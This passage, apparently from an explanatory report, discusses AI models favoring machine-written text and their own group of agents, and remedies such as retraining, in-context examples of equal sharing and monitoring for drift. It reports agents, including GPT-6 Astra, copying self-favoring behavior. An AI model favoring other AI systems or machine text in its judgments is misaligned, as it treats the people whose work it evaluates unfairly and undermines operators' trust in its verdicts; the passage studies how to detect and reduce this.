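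A mistake in retraining is harder to undo, and it can spread to tasks where the original bias was absent. Suppose a model favors machine-written advertisements, so a developer trains it to mark down machine style. The model may then mark down machine-written summaries too, even if it judged those fairly before. Retraining makes more sense once the developer has measured the bias on each kind of task and found that it consistently goes in the same direction.

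### Norms an agent can observe

Something like a human norm can operate within a single context. In Chen's experiments, most models showed little or no favoritism when given scripted histories in which everyone shared equally. The agents didn't need a lasting memory, because the prompt contained the record of what others had done.

This remedy avoids most of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, because an agent that follows a norm of equal sharing doesn't have to notice a bias or estimate its size. It can copy a history of 5–5 splits, whereas a warning to "be less biased" would leave it to work out how much to change.

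An operator could therefore start a team of agents with a few rounds of equal sharing. But the agents' real behavior then becomes part of the history. If some start favoring their own group, others may copy them, as GPT-6 Astra did when a script showed it groups that favored themselves. The operator would need to keep checking the record, and perhaps restore the examples of equal sharing when the agents drift. Chen found that a public reprimand restored agents' identification with their group more than repayment did. This suggests that a visible response to unfairness might also help, but the experiment didn't test whether a reprimand makes agents fairer to outsiders.

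Equal sharing is a suitable norm when two recipients have the same claim to the points. But a model judge usually has to choose between things of different quality. A norm of choosing human-written text half the time would be a quota, and it would make the judge reject the better text in some comparisons whenever one side deserved to win more than half the time.

For content favoritism, the examples in the prompt would have to show good judgments rather than equal ones. An operator could include several pairs of product descriptions with verdicts from human shoppers, some favoring the human text and some the machine's. The judge might then learn to ignore style, or it might only copy how often each kind of text won. To tell which, the operator could vary the proportion of machine-written winners in the examples and test the judge on the same new pairs each time. If its verdicts shifted with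 the proportion, it would be copying how often each kind won.
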